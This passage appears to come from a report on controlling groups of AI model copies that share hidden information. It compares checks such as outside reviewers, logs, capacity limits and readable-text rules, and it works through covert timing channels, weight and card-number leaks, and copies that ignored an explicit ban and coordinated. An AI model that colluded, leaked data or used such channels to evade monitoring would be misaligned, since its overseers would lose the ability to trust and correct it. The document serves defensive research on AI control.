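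Choosing an auditor at random from copies of the same model would not have this benefit, because every possible auditor would belong to the same pool. The payment company would have to choose a reviewer from models outside the pool, and should not let A pick the reviewer or decide what the reviewer sees. The company could find out how often the new reviewer was wrong by checking its answers against measurements such as the bank's records.

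### Keeping secrets and records

Dividing information among the copies no longer works if they share everything. If the company told C but not A about a planned security test, A would still know at once. Many of the separations in Drexler's proposal would fail in the same way if the systems were such copies.

The company can still keep information from the whole group. It can draw test inputs only after A and B have finished the code, or have a program choose which refunds to audit without telling any copy. It can also wipe the copies' memory between jobs, but this works only if it wipes every place they could have left information, including shared folders and temporary files.

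Records also remain useful, as long as software outside the copies' control writes them. A log of every command could show that nobody ran the security test, even if every message between the copies was unreadable. It could also show which copy released the code. But that copy might have acted on another copy's decision, so the company should consider pausing all of them.

It would be easier to tell from the log what happened than why. The company could save the copies' internal messages in case better tools for reading them appear, but this could take a lot of storage. At 131 kilobytes per token, as in the earlier example, caches for the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents wrote would take about 17 million gigabytes. The company could instead save the text, which would take far less room, and recompute the caches from it.

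### Limiting how much a channel can carry

Computer security has long dealt with messages that nobody can read by limiting how much information can get through. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run an untrusted program on private data without the program leaking the data to the program's owner. Leaks are especially hard to notice because they usually leave no evidence, unlike the wrong answers from a program that does its job badly.

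A program might leak information through ordinary storage, such as a temporary file that the owner can open, or through a legitimate output, such as the amount on its bill. Lampson used the term "covert channel" for a route that nobody intended for communication. For example, a program can compute heavily for a while and then sit idle, and another program on the same machine can detect the change in its own speed.

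The payment company's copies could do this even if the company cut every normal link between them. Suppose A and D share a test server. Each minute, A either runs a heavy job to send a 1 or does nothing to send a 0, and D reads each bit by timing its own work. A could send up to 1,440 bits a day this way, or about 180 characters of plain text.

The company could block this channel by keeping the server equally busy all the time, but that would waste much of the server's capacity. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested the less wasteful option of limiting how much information each covert channel can carry. For example, the company could add random delays so that A would need to repeat each bit many times.

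The US Department of Defense set numerical thresholds for this idea in its 1985 standard for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, classes a covert channel's bandwidth as high if it exceeds 100 bits a second, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It describes less than 1 bit a second as acceptable in most settings. It also recommends that systems be able to audit any covert channel that may carry more than 1 bit every ten seconds.

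The table applies these thresholds to the 20-word message and the example model discussed earlier. It assumes that the sender transmits the cache uncompressed.

| Speed of channel | Most it can carry in a day | Time to send the message as text | Time to send its cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits a second | 1.1 megabytes | 5 seconds | 3 days |
| 1 bit a second | 11 kilobytes | 8 minutes | 11 months |
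| 1 bit every ten seconds | 1.1 kilobytes | 77 minutes | 9 years |

These limits would make it impractical to send whole caches but would still allow many short messages. If the 63,000 ordinary messages on OpenAI's July message board averaged 20 words, agents could have sent them all at 67 bits a second. The board, which helped about 700 agents attack another company, would therefore have fallen below the Orange Book's threshold for a high-capacity channel. A company would need much lower limits to stop copies from coordinating.

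Capacity limits protect large files better than small secrets. A model with 8 billion weights stored at 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes, which would take about 40 years to leak through a single channel at 100 bits a second. With 10,000 such channels, it would take about a day and a half, so the company has to limit the total capacity across all channels. A 16-digit card number contains only about 53 bits and could leak in less than a minute at 1 bit a second.

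If the copies already share everything, a limit on how much information can pass between them has failed, but the same kind of limit can still work between the group and the rest of the world.

### Keeping communication slow and readable by rule

A company could try to avoid this situation by requiring copies to communicate slowly and in readable text, but this would delay large projects. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents would have needed nearly 15 years to send their 2.7 million messages if they had been limited to the 500 a day that the payment company's engineer can read.

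Keeping messages readable would be a much smaller sacrifice. A company whose copies kept communicating in text would lose the speed of exchanging caches but little accuracy, and would still need automated readers to keep up with the messages. This tradeoff seems reasonable where mistakes would be serious, although a competitor that accepted the risk could run more copies for the same money.

Developers can enforce part of this rule themselves. Copies can't normally exchange caches unless the surrounding software supports it, so developers can leave that feature out. They can also route every official message through a program that accepts only text. But that program would let through a phrase such as "ledger as on Tuesday", because it checks the format and can't test whether people will understand the meaning.

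Telling the copies to follow the rule is much weaker. In Tan and colleagues' quiz, copies of Qwen3-8B used 98 to 99 percent of the answers they found on the wiki, despite an explicit ban. Some other models obeyed the ban, so a company would have to test each model, including each new version.

A government or customer would also need to know whether the developer was following the rule. Besides the disclosures and written policy described earlier, Redwood Research wants companies to reveal how many researchers and roughly what share of their research computing power they devote to designs that could hide reasoning. It argues that companies should assess such designs early, because stopping a prototype costs less than abandoning a finished model. But a company could follow its published policy and still accept unreadable communication.

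The rule's most serious weakness is that it has to cover every channel. Lampson thought there was probably no rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. OpenAI had not planned for its package store to become a channel. So a company that keeps official messages readable would still need checks that work when copies communicate some other way.

The table shows what each check needs and how much of that check still works if copies share everything at once and nobody can read what they share.

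| Check | What it needs | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checkers and tests run by ordinary software | A correct description of the desired result, and software the copies cannot alter | All of it, for properties the company can specify |
| Tests the copies have not seen | New tests that no copy can learn in advance | Good detection of common faults, poor detection of deliberate, well-hidden ones |
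| Outside measurement | Instruments or records the copies cannot change | All of it, though often only after harm has begun |
| Limits on permissions, computing power and spending | Outside enforcement and limits on the whole group | All of it, unless many permitted steps add up to harm |
| Human approval | Few enough decisions, and evidence from outside the group | Most of it, where people can see the effects beforehand |
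| Review by other copies | Independence | Detection of some honest mistakes, but not of anything the group hides |
| Review by differently trained models | Independence, and a reviewer and evidence chosen by the company | Part of it, because different models still share some errors and can collude |
| Dividing information | No unplanned channels between the parties | Nothing between copies, but the company can keep secrets from the whole group |
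| Records | Observed actions and secure storage, plus legible messages to explain motives | What the group did, but often not why |
| Capacity limits | Low total bandwidth across all channels | Nothing between copies, but protection against large leaks to the outside |
| Slow, readable communication by rule | Low bandwidth, legibility and observation of every channel | Nothing, because the copies have already got around the rule |
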